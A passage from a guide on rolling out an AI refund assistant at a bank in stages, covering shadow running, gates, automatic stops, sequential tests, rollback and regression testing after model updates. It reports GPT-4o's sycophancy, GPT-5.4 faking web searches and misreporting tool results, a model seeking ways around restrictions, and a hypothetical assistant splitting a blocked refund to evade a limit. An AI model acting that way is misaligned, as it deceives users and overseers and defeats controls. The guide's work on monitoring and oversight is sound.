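NIST also recommends documenting risks that nobody can measure and explaining why they can't be measured. The bank's risk register should therefore include an entry for attacks its red team hasn't thought of, with the expected frequency left blank. Otherwise, the bank will tend to focus only on the risks that have numbers.

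A bank could combine the two documents, taking its decision procedure from NIST and its rules for agents from IMDA, but it would have to set its own failure limits because neither document provides them.

### How the loop breaks

Teams often close a finding when a developer says the repair is finished. NIST suggests measuring how many recommendations from security checks and incidents an organisation implements. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the repairs work. Suppose the bank has closed 36 findings, retested 21 of them, and found that three of the repairs had failed. If the other 15 repairs are equally reliable, about two of them have also failed. The bank should report the share of findings that passed a retest, and someone other than the person who made the repair should close the finding.

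Writing general policy too early causes a different problem. The bank needs failure limits and stopping rules before a pilot, but it can't yet know which permanent controls will work. If it adopts a policy in the first month requiring staff to approve every refund, it may later discover that they approve almost everything without reading it. By then, other departments may have built their own processes around the rule. Agencies following California's policy run a similar risk, because they identify and address problems such as bias and hallucination during the proof of concept, before they have tested with personal records. A rule with an expiry date would protect customers during the pilot and force the bank to look at the results before making the rule permanent.

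Organisations also learn the wrong lessons when departments report only their successful pilots. Suppose ten departments test assistants that are no better than the existing process, and each pilot has a one-in-five chance of appearing to succeed by luck. On average, two departments will report a success. If the other eight don't report their results, the board will see two promising pilots and no failures. The bank can prevent this by listing every pilot when it starts and requiring a report on each, including those that end early. NIST also recommends recording near-misses. For the refund assistant, these would include improper refund requests that ordinary code blocked.

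Some pilots never reach a decision because users like the tool, the team keeps asking for more evidence, and nobody wants to approve or cancel it. A pilot that handles 2,000 conversations a month would handle 24,000 in a year, under a risk acceptance that covered only the first 2,000. The bank can set an end date at the start and stop access on that date unless a named manager signs an extension. The extension should state what evidence is missing and how many more conversations the bank needs to collect it.

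## Expanding use in stages

The bank gives the refund assistant more customers, or more freedom to act, one stage at a time, because the clean pilot doesn't justify giving it all 100,000 monthly conversations.

### What each stage adds

In shadow running, the assistant receives real conversations and writes replies, but only graders see the replies. Staff still serve the customers, and any refund the assistant requests goes to the dummy ledger. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this stage for medical AI because historical data may not capture the mix of live cases or the conditions in which they are handled. For the bank, live cases would include the questions customers ask in the week a new fee appears.

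Shadow running tests only one reply at a time. If the assistant would have asked for a date but the employee apologises instead, the customer responds to the apology, and the bank never sees how the conversation would have gone with the assistant.

The bank can start shadow running before the pilot and continue it for customers who don't have the assistant yet, so that later stages have something to compare with. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Penda's tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians to receive the alerts and ran the tool in shadow for the rest.

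In the first month, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than in the shadow group, whose alerts were hidden. Penda found that the alerts were generally good, so clinicians were often ignoring sound advice. Coaching and individual feedback then lowered the share substantially. Penda needed the shadow group to know how many problems clinicians would have corrected without the alerts.

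Shadow running can also catch faults that a sandbox misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that shadow running caught 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests had missed in upgrades to a simulated robot. The share could be very different for a bank's assistant. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that even medicine has no standard method for shadow running, so a supplier's claim to have completed it means little unless the supplier also states how many outputs people graded.

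A cheaper alternative is to replay old conversations up to a customer's message and have the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that forecasts made this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured in real use. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. A similar miss on costly wrong advice at the bank would put the forecast well below limit B's 10 per 100,000 and the real rate at more than three times that limit.

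Having staff use a system, with review, shows what people do with its output. Lloyds Banking Group had about 7,000 employees try its financial assistant before a public launch planned for 2026, and Retail Banker International reported 12,000 trials. That averages fewer than two per employee, so the trials could reveal more about first impressions than about habits.

When a small share of customers use the assistant directly, no reviewer checks its answers first. The bank can then see how customers respond to those answers and how many give up and phone. It should choose these customers at random. It should also keep each customer in the same group, because someone who switched groups could get conflicting answers about the same fee.

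As a larger share of customers uses the tool, rarer faults appear, more fraudsters encounter it and the load increases. Load can cause trouble even earlier. Penda's tool slowed down as simultaneous requests increased, which nobody had seen in testing before deployment. At full use, the bank also reaches the customers whom every earlier stage left out.

GOV.UK Chat, a UK government chatbot that answers questions from official guidance, went through most of these stages. UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* describes a small internal trial followed by one with around 1,000 users in central government. A later trial was open to up to 15,000 business users, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. Nearly 70% of early users found the prototype useful, but Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026)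 explains that these tests also exposed weaknesses in accuracy and safety. The team used the findings to develop six evaluation criteria, including whether answers kept to the retrieved guidance.

In the mobile app, 641 testers asked GOV.UK Chat 2,670 questions in four weeks, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team released the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 to observe real use. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the full launch seven weeks later.

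By then, the app's 563,000 registered users could opt in, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). If a tenth of them did so and asked questions at the testers' rate, they would ask about 235,000 in four weeks. There was good reason for the seven quiet weeks, because a fault affecting one question in 10,000 would have had a 23% chance of appearing among the testers' questions, but at this higher volume would appear about 23 times every four weeks.

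### Widening what the assistant may do

The bank can also increase the assistant's autonomy in stages. The assistant might first suggest refunds, then issue them with an employee's approval, and finally issue them alone. It can be at different stages for different tasks. For example, it could answer product questions alone for 10% of customers while staff still approve every refund. The bank could then let it pay refunds of up to $10 alone before raising the limit to $50. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Lloyds similarly planned to add features gradually after launching its assistant, which can carry out payments.

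The approval stage provides direct evidence of how often the assistant would make mistakes if it acted alone. Suppose staff correctly reject 40 of 10,000 proposed refunds. At that rate, an assistant handling 20,000 refunds a month without approval would pay about 80 that should have been rejected, worth $2,400 at an average of $30 each. The actual number would be higher if staff had also approved some bad requests without reading them.

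The bank should avoid giving the AI a wider audience and more autonomy in the same stage. If complaints then doubled, the bank wouldn't know which change to reverse.

### How large each stage should be

Suppose the assistant gives costly wrong advice in exactly 1 conversation in 10,000, the most that limit B allows, and that conversations are independent.

| Stage | Conversations | Expected costly errors | Chance of at least one |
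|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use with review | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Small share of customers | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Wider share | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Full use, one month | 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A stage with a 95% chance of containing a failure will contain three on average, however rare the failure is. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, for example, the bank would need 300,000 conversations to have that chance of seeing it, and would expect three failures among them. If three harmed customers would be too many, the bank shouldn't plan to discover that failure in live use. It has to look for it in shadow running or reviewed drafts, or make it impossible with a fixed control.

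Small stages are much better at limiting the damage from an assistant that is far worse than expected. If the assistant made a costly error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the first 2,000 would probably contain one, and staff could correct it before the customer saw it. If the bank had gone straight to full use, about 100 customers would have received costly wrong advice in the first month.

The bank can use the rule of three to decide how far to expand. At the pilot's upper bound of 0.15%, a stage of 10,000 conversations would produce 15 costly errors. In general, the bank should prepare for a number of errors equal to three times the size of the next stage, divided by the number of conversations so far, all without a costly error. If the bank can compensate ten customers, the next stage should have no more than about 6,700 conversations. This calculation assumes the next customers ask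 the same mix of questions as the previous ones.

The bank also needs to notice the failures. If reviewers read a random 5% of the 30,000 conversations in the third stage, they have only a 14% chance of seeing a costly error. Complaints will reveal some of the errors they miss, but often late. A customer who is wrongly told in early May that a loan payment can wait may not discover the mistake until a penalty appears in June. If each stage lasted two weeks, the bank would have widened use twice by then.

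### Gates and automatic stops

A gate should test whether the results are good and whether the bank has looked hard enough. Before moving from 10,000 conversations to 30,000, the bank might require that:

- graders have checked a random sample of answers large enough to show that the assistant meets limit A
- the bank has found and repaired the cause of every confirmed costly error
- six weeks have passed since the stage began, so that late complaints can arrive
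- engineers have successfully rehearsed a rollback in the past month

If the assistant misses any of these, it stays at its current stage or returns to an earlier one.

Zhou recommends deciding before a limited rollout begins what would stop it. Software can enforce some of these criteria automatically, such as the sandbox's halt on duplicate refunds. But it can't reliably recognise costly wrong advice, so any reviewer who confirms a case should be able to stop the rollout without calling a meeting.

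Use should never be widened automatically. If the grading program crashes and records no errors, an automatic gate could treat that as a passing result and give the assistant to another 20,000 customers. An unnecessary stop does less harm, since it usually only sends customers back to staff for a while.

### Checking the results repeatedly

The bank will want to look at the results every day, but ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when repeated like this. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the bank tested each week's answers separately for ten weeks, its chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

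Testing a growing total causes the same problem, although the risk rises more slowly because each total includes the previous one. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a simulation that compared six equally good models 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods wrongly ranked some models above others in 30–51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated looks. With a single planned look, the ordinary methods made this error in less than 4% of runs.

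Checking results repeatedly can also lead a team to expand use of an inadequate assistant, if the team may do so on the first day the results look acceptable and one day's results are good by chance. The earlier rule of stopping a 500-conversation pilot at the tenth wrong answer doesn't have this problem, because its false-alarm rate covers the whole pilot.

A sequential test keeps its error rate low however often the bank looks. For limit A, which allows 1% of answers to be materially wrong, the bank could keep two scores that both start at 1. After grading each answer, it multiplies them as follows:

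| Graded answer | Stop score | Pass score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| Correct | × 0.9899 | × 1.00505 |

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a different error rate divided by its probability at the 1% limit. The stop score uses an error rate of 2%, so a wrong answer doubles it (2% ÷ 1%) and a correct one lowers it slightly (98% ÷ 99%). The pass score uses an error rate of 0.5%.

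The bank stops the rollout if the stop score reaches 20, and treats limit A as met if the pass score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the stop score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The same is true of the pass score if the true error rate is 1% or higher.

An assistant that makes no mistakes passes after 595 answers, and each wrong answer adds about 139 to that number. At a true error rate of 0.5%, passing takes about 1,900 answers on average. At 5%, the stop score reaches 20 after about 130 answers. Because the bank can check the results at any time, it needs more answers than it would for a single test planned in advance, which would require only about 300 with no mistakes.

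After a long run of correct answers, the stop score is close to zero, so it would respond slowly if the assistant became worse. The bank can reset the score at the start of each stage, but each reset adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods for detecting such changes should be central to monitoring deployed models.

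*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes another approach, stopping an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. It warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if testers choose later questions based on earlier results, or if the model changes during the evaluation. The same cautions apply to the two scores, so the bank should grade randomly chosen answers and start again after a model update.

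### Rolling back

A rollback has to restore everything that affects the system's answers, including the model version, system prompt, documents, filters and tools. If engineers restore only the model, it may run with instructions written for the newer version. They also need a plan for conversations in progress.

Rollbacks don't always work. In Qin and colleagues' robot simulation, they succeeded in 79.8% of cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. A chatbot is easier to replace than software that is moving a robot, but the bank should still rehearse a rollback with real traffic from a small share of customers.

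Returning to the old version doesn't correct the advice the faulty version has already given. The bank needs a list of the customers who received that advice, so that staff can contact them before a missed payment leads to a penalty.

To return to the old process, the bank also needs enough staff to run it. If staff need six minutes per conversation, 100,000 conversations a month take 10,000 hours, the work of roughly 67 full-time employees. Once those employees have left, the bank can't return all its customers to them. It could permanently send a tenth of conversations to staff, which would preserve some of their skills and provide a comparison group, but it would still need a way to bring in more people quickly.

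### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model supported delusions.

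OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material before release, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users in the trial had liked the model.

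Part of the problem was that training and testing used similar feedback. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to please users could do well in the test by pleasing them. The bank would make the same mistake if it judged the refund assistant by customer satisfaction, since customers would probably be happy with an assistant that granted every refund.

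OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days monitoring the update, which all the intended users already had. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

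OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes offer an early trial to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second, OpenAI is unusually candid about its decision to launch, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so readers can't judge how much weight such unease deserves. A bank could respond to a vague concern by holding the rollout at its current stage, rather than cancelling it, while someone turns the concern into a test.

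### The dispute over learning from real users

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend releasing AI gradually and learning from its use. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and cites its experience with the long-running model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for limiting the first release of its browser agent to a pilot. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company as saying that internal testing can't reproduce the specific requests people make, the websites they visit and the malicious content they encounter.

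Penda's experience supports this view, because the slow responses and ignored alerts came to light in working clinics. It also shows that delay can be harmful, since waiting for a perfect test would have left patients with higher error rates. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it. However, OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, and the share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

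The sycophancy episode gives the defenders much weaker support. Expert testers had noticed something before launch, and a specific test might have confirmed it. OpenAI's researchers also found that replaying old conversations would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of the first model that used it. Developers can easily say that a failure appears only in real use when they haven't looked for it. The claim is more convincing for failures caused by heavy load, new attacks and changes in people's behaviour over weeks.

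Critics object that the public bears the risk without agreeing to it. ChatGPT's users had no chance to agree to the April update, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. Even Penda's much more careful study, which an ethics committee had approved, didn't ask patients for separate consent to the AI tool. Patients signed a general form that covered research use of their data and follow-up calls. The study left out visits by patients who declined, but their clinicians could still have used the tool. Patients' main protections were that clinicians made every decision and that Penda had audited 100 responses from an earlier version without finding any unsafe ones.

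Asking customers to opt in, as GOV.UK Chat does, answers much of this objection but makes the early users less representative. It also can't cover everyone affected. One holder of a joint account might agree to use the refund assistant, and the other might lose money because of its mistake. Abbas and colleagues argue for capping, by default, the probability of harm to people who didn't accept the risk, instead of putting a price on that harm. They also want the cap to apply to each affected group, because an acceptable average can hide a much higher failure rate for some people.

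Another criticism is that developers may learn too little from the failures they find. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the AI commentator Zvi accepts that gradual deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but compares patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb. The bank can check which it is doing by recording the cause of every failure. If the third double refund has the same cause as the first, the bank is exposing customers to risk without learning from it.

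A bank has a good case for live stages when it has already tried shadow running and staff-reviewed drafts, customers know they are talking to an AI and can easily reach a person, and the bank can find and compensate anyone it harms. Questions about ordinary fees could meet these conditions. Advice to customers who are behind on their loans probably wouldn't, because a missed payment can damage a credit record for years. Staff could keep reviewing those replies while the assistant answers other customers alone. Success with the other customers wouldn't justify ending the review, because those conversations would provide no evidence of how well the assistant advises people who are behind on their loans.

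## Retesting when the model changes

Results from a sandbox, pilot or rollout describe one version of the refund assistant. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the rollout, the bank has to decide which earlier results still hold and how many stages to repeat.

### Changes that can void earlier results

An announced upgrade is the easiest change to handle because the bank can test the new version before switching to it. But the bank can't put off the switch forever. Badagi and colleagues observe that suppliers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release.

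Suppliers also change their services without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse in 2025, even though customers' software was calling the same model in the same way throughout. At one point, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug inserted stray characters into answers.

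A model can also become unavailable overnight. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A bank that relied on Fable 5 would have had to send every customer to staff until then, unless it had already tested a replacement.

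Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a technique that could help cyberattackers. The classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests instead. Test results from early June therefore no longer described the service sold as Fable 5.

The bank's own changes are probably the most frequent. Zhou points out that new prompt templates, retrieval methods and documents can change an application's behaviour without any visible change to its code. For example, after the bank publishes a new fee policy, the assistant may start retrieving it for questions about fees charged under the old one.

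### Version pinning and its limits

Version pinning means requesting an exact version of a model, usually identified by a date, instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. Research cited by Chishti and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, even though the model's name stayed the same. The bank should pin the exact version and keep a matching record of its own prompts, documents, filters and tools. It also needs this record for a rollback.

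Pinning fixes the model but not necessarily everything the supplier runs around it. Anthropic has kept adjusting Fable 5's safeguards since launch, and a different model may answer requests that the safeguards block. At first, users couldn't see some of these switches. Fortune (2026) reported that after AI researchers complained, Anthropic made them visible to users and gave software customers a reason for them. The bank should log which model answered each request, or it could attribute one model's mistakes to another.

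A supplier can still retire a pinned model, or a government order can remove it, so the bank needs a second model that has passed the same tests. In June 2026 an older model from the same supplier would have been enough. A model from a different supplier would also protect the bank if the first supplier's whole service failed.

Staying on an old version is also a security risk. Claude Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a bank that stayed on Opus 4.8 to avoid retesting would have kept that model's known weaknesses.

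To detect silent changes, Badagi and colleagues recommend running the prompt tests at least daily and investigating any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% within a week. This threshold would detect a badly broken service, but it is too lenient for the refund assistant. If the share of correct answers fell from 99.5% to 98.5%, the error rate would triple and exceed limit A without triggering the alarm. The bank should therefore base its alarm on errors and also grade a random sample of live answers.

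### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the bank has a regression suite of 1,000 hard cases. The old version of the assistant passes 950 of them and the new version passes 960, which looks like a modest improvement. Comparing the versions case by case gives more detail:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 925 | 25 |
| Old version failed | 35 | 15 |

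The new version has fixed 35 cases and broken 25. The regression rate is the share of previously correct cases that the new version gets wrong:

regression rate = 25 ÷ 950 = 2.6%

The 25 cases that got worse could matter more than the 35 improvements. If three of the new answers include the false claim that customers can delay a loan payment, the bank has good reason to reject the update, even if the other 22 only leave out a polite closing line. Customers may also have come to rely on answers that used to be right.

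The update may not have caused all 25 failures, because the assistant's answers vary from run to run. The bank can check by running the old version again. If 10 of its 950 passes become failures, the update probably caused only about 15. The overall improvement is also uncertain. If a changed case were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about a quarter of the time.

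How the bank builds its suite also affects the comparison. Badagi and colleagues recommend including borderline requests, attacks, and failures that earlier prompt changes have fixed. The fixed failures are among the first cases to check after an update, since a new model may interpret the same wording differently. But developers adjusted the old version until it passed those cases, which gives it an advantage. The suite also contains no failures that only the new version would produce. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues advise testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one.

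They also define a measure of behavioural drift that needs no correct answers. It compares what the two versions decided to do, such as answer, decline, pass the case to a person or authorise an action:

outcome drift = requests with a different type of outcome ÷ requests compared

Suppose the bank gives both versions the same 1,000 ordinary requests and the outcome changes in 40, a drift of 4%. In ten of those, the new version pays a refund that the old one refused. At full volume, that would be about 1,000 extra refunds a month, or $30,000 at an average of $30. The new decisions may be correct, so somebody has to read the ten cases, which takes little time.

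Outcome drift doesn't measure changes in an answer's content. If both versions of the model explain a fee but only the new one gets the amount wrong, the type of outcome is the same. The measure is practical to run on many thousands of requests, but the bank still has to grade a sample of the answers.

### What the 2026 studies found

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured regressions across 23 versions of models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. Each version graded how well passages of text answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human assessor's. Newer versions were not consistently better.

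These are some of the results for the simpler of two prompts:

| Change of model | Judgments that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

The paper describes its regression rates as shares of the judgments that the first model got right, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all judgments. Measured as shares of the first model's correct judgments, as for the refund assistant, the rates are much higher. Llama 3 was right only about 23% of the time, so the upgrade to Llama 3.1 lost roughly 29% of its correct judgments, even though overall accuracy rose to about 39%. GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had made correctly wrong.

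Yu and colleagues warn that switching to an older model, perhaps for its lower price, can do more damage than upgrading. This is true for the Llama models, but it follows from their average accuracy. The newer model is 15 percentage points more accurate, which is exactly the difference between the downgrade rate and the upgrade rate.

The smallest rates may partly reflect ordinary variation. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found almost identical averages, but an average can stay the same while individual judgments change. Grading search results is also quite different from deciding refunds, so the bank can't use these rates as forecasts for its assistant. They are more relevant to its LLM judge. If the bank changed the judge and the assistant together, it couldn't tell which change had moved the score. It should first have the new judge regrade answers that experts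 have already marked.

The validation in *Test Before You Deploy* is much smaller. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, ran each prompt three to five times and checked many of the results by hand. Code for logging in users and querying databases remained stable across versions, but structured output did not. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped the requested data in extra information. The refund assistant could fail in the same way, because the bank's software can only carry out refund requests that are in the expected format.

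One function that Sonnet 4 had written correctly failed a test the next day, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had silently changed. It could also have been chance. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would pass three runs in a row about half the time. The researchers report no regression rates and acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition. Their more useful contribution is a procedure in which the deploying organisation writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by risk and blocks any update that fails a group, even if it improves results in another.

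The bank could save a lot of work if it could predict which requests an update would break, because it could then send only those to staff or to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict these failures in small open models. They studied five updates within model families, plus the larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

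The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for easier mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, measuring how far the update had changed the probabilities of the words in an answer helped more often. Neither sign was reliable across all the updates.

Confidence was also less useful under realistic conditions. When the researchers considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly, sorting them from lowest to highest confidence put a regression ahead of a non-regression 82–85% of the time on one multiple-choice benchmark. In live use, nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

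Sheng and Lu then tried returning the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This repaired some regressions but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a benchmark of 164 programming problems. These warning signs also require access to a model's internal calculations, which suppliers of rented models generally don't provide, so for now the bank has to find regressions by running the cases.

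### How Deployment Simulation works

A regression suite contains the cases somebody thought to save. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) sets out the full procedure for replaying old conversations, which the last section introduced. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
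2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the live service.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a way of grading each kind, count how often it occurs and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harmful content to false claims of having finished a task. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered the final set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team inspected the results. They analysed the earlier models retrospectively.

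The main result is that the simulation predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. In the 13 cases where the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the existing tests 7 times (54%). Only four of those cases involved GPT-5.4. When smaller changes are included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

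The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, but some were much closer. GPT-5.2 had misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. Such a warning would help the bank, because an assistant that misreports tool results might tell customers that failed refunds had gone through. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21.

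The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also compares the forecasts with the much simpler assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. Where rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. A bank most needs to know about these cases, but it can't identify them beforehand.

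The researchers found the main source of forecast error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest forecast errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank can run the same check before an upgrade. If the current assistant makes twice as many mistakes in a replay as it does in service, the bank should repair the simulation before trusting a forecast for the next version.

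Outside testers can't usually see a supplier's conversations, so OpenAI's researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat version was right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank with no chatbot history would probably do better with its own call-centre records than with WildChat, since they at least contain its customers' questions.

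For the refund assistant, replaying 30,000 old conversations at no more than 4 cents each would cost at most $1,200. Experts would need 1,500 hours to read all the replies. If they read only those flagged by an LLM judge with a specificity of 0.97, they would spend about 45 hours on some 900 false alarms. That workload is manageable, but a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss one failure in ten.

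The method has several limitations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It simulates a single reply, so it can't show a customer being misled gradually over several messages. Few ordinary conversations involve determined attackers, and OpenAI still recommends red-teaming. The main study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, which may resemble a bank's uses more closely than casual chats do. Finally, the conversations were with the old model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things.

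### When the new model can do more

A more capable model can fail in ways that no saved case covers. Suppose the old assistant could handle only one fee at a time, while the new one can plan several steps. When ordinary code rejects a $70 refund, the new assistant might split it into two refunds of $35. The old model never tried this, so the regression suite has no test for it. OpenAI's long-running model also surprised the company by looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

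A more skilled model can also carry out attacks that used to fail, as in RedTeamCUA, so the bank should check how often its old assistant attempted something harmful and failed. Before running the suite, it could give a few testers several days to find out what the new version can do that the old one couldn't. At least one of them should know the tools well enough to recognise an unintended use. The bank can then write new tests for those abilities, or remove access that the assistant doesn't need.

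People also delegate more to a better system. A customer who used to ask about one fee might now write, "Check all my fees this year and get back whatever you can." Suppose the old assistant made one decision per conversation and was wrong 1% of the time, while the new one makes five decisions and gets each wrong 0.5% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 2.5% of conversations will now contain a mistake, up from 1%, even though the error rate per decision has halved.

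Staff may also read better drafts less carefully, so the bank should measure their attention again. A regression suite tests the model without customers or staff, so it can't detect either change in behaviour. The bank can detect them only by running another period of limited use and checking what customers ask for and which errors staff miss.

### Which changes send the assistant back

The bank could adopt rules like these before the rollout starts, so that a team with a deadline doesn't decide for itself that an update is minor:

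| Change | What to test | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New or corrected document | Questions that the document could affect | Current stage |
| Edited prompt or filter | Full regression suite, attacks and honest requests | A small share of current users, then the current stage |
| Minor model update, or new supplier safeguards | The same, plus outcome drift on recent conversations | Shadow running, then a small share of customers |
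| New model generation or different supplier | Everything, with fresh cases and a new red-team exercise | Sandbox, then use by staff with review |
| New tool or wider permissions | Threat model, permission checks and attacks through the tool | Sandbox, then staff approval of each action |
| Unexplained drift | Repeated runs, and logs from before and after it began | No further expansion, or the old process if results exceed a limit |

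When the model changes, the bank must also restart its count of clean conversations. It can't add 20,000 from the old version to 10,000 from the new one and claim 30,000, because the rule of three assumes a single failure rate. After a small correction to one document, it can reasonably keep the count for questions unrelated to that document.

Badagi and colleagues warn against changing the model and the prompts together. They recommend testing the new model with the existing prompts first, then editing the prompts. A good model can look bad in that first test because developers wrote the prompts for its predecessor. The bank can run all four combinations of old and new models and prompts in the sandbox, where a poor result harms nobody.

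If every edit required weeks of testing, the team would save up its edits and release them together, which would make failures harder to trace. It might also postpone security improvements. The lighter rules for small changes reduce this problem, but they allow small losses to add up. If each of 20 edits raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, testing would probably not detect any single increase, but together they would add two percentage points. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full gate, as well as with the one it replaces.

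### How quickly evidence ages

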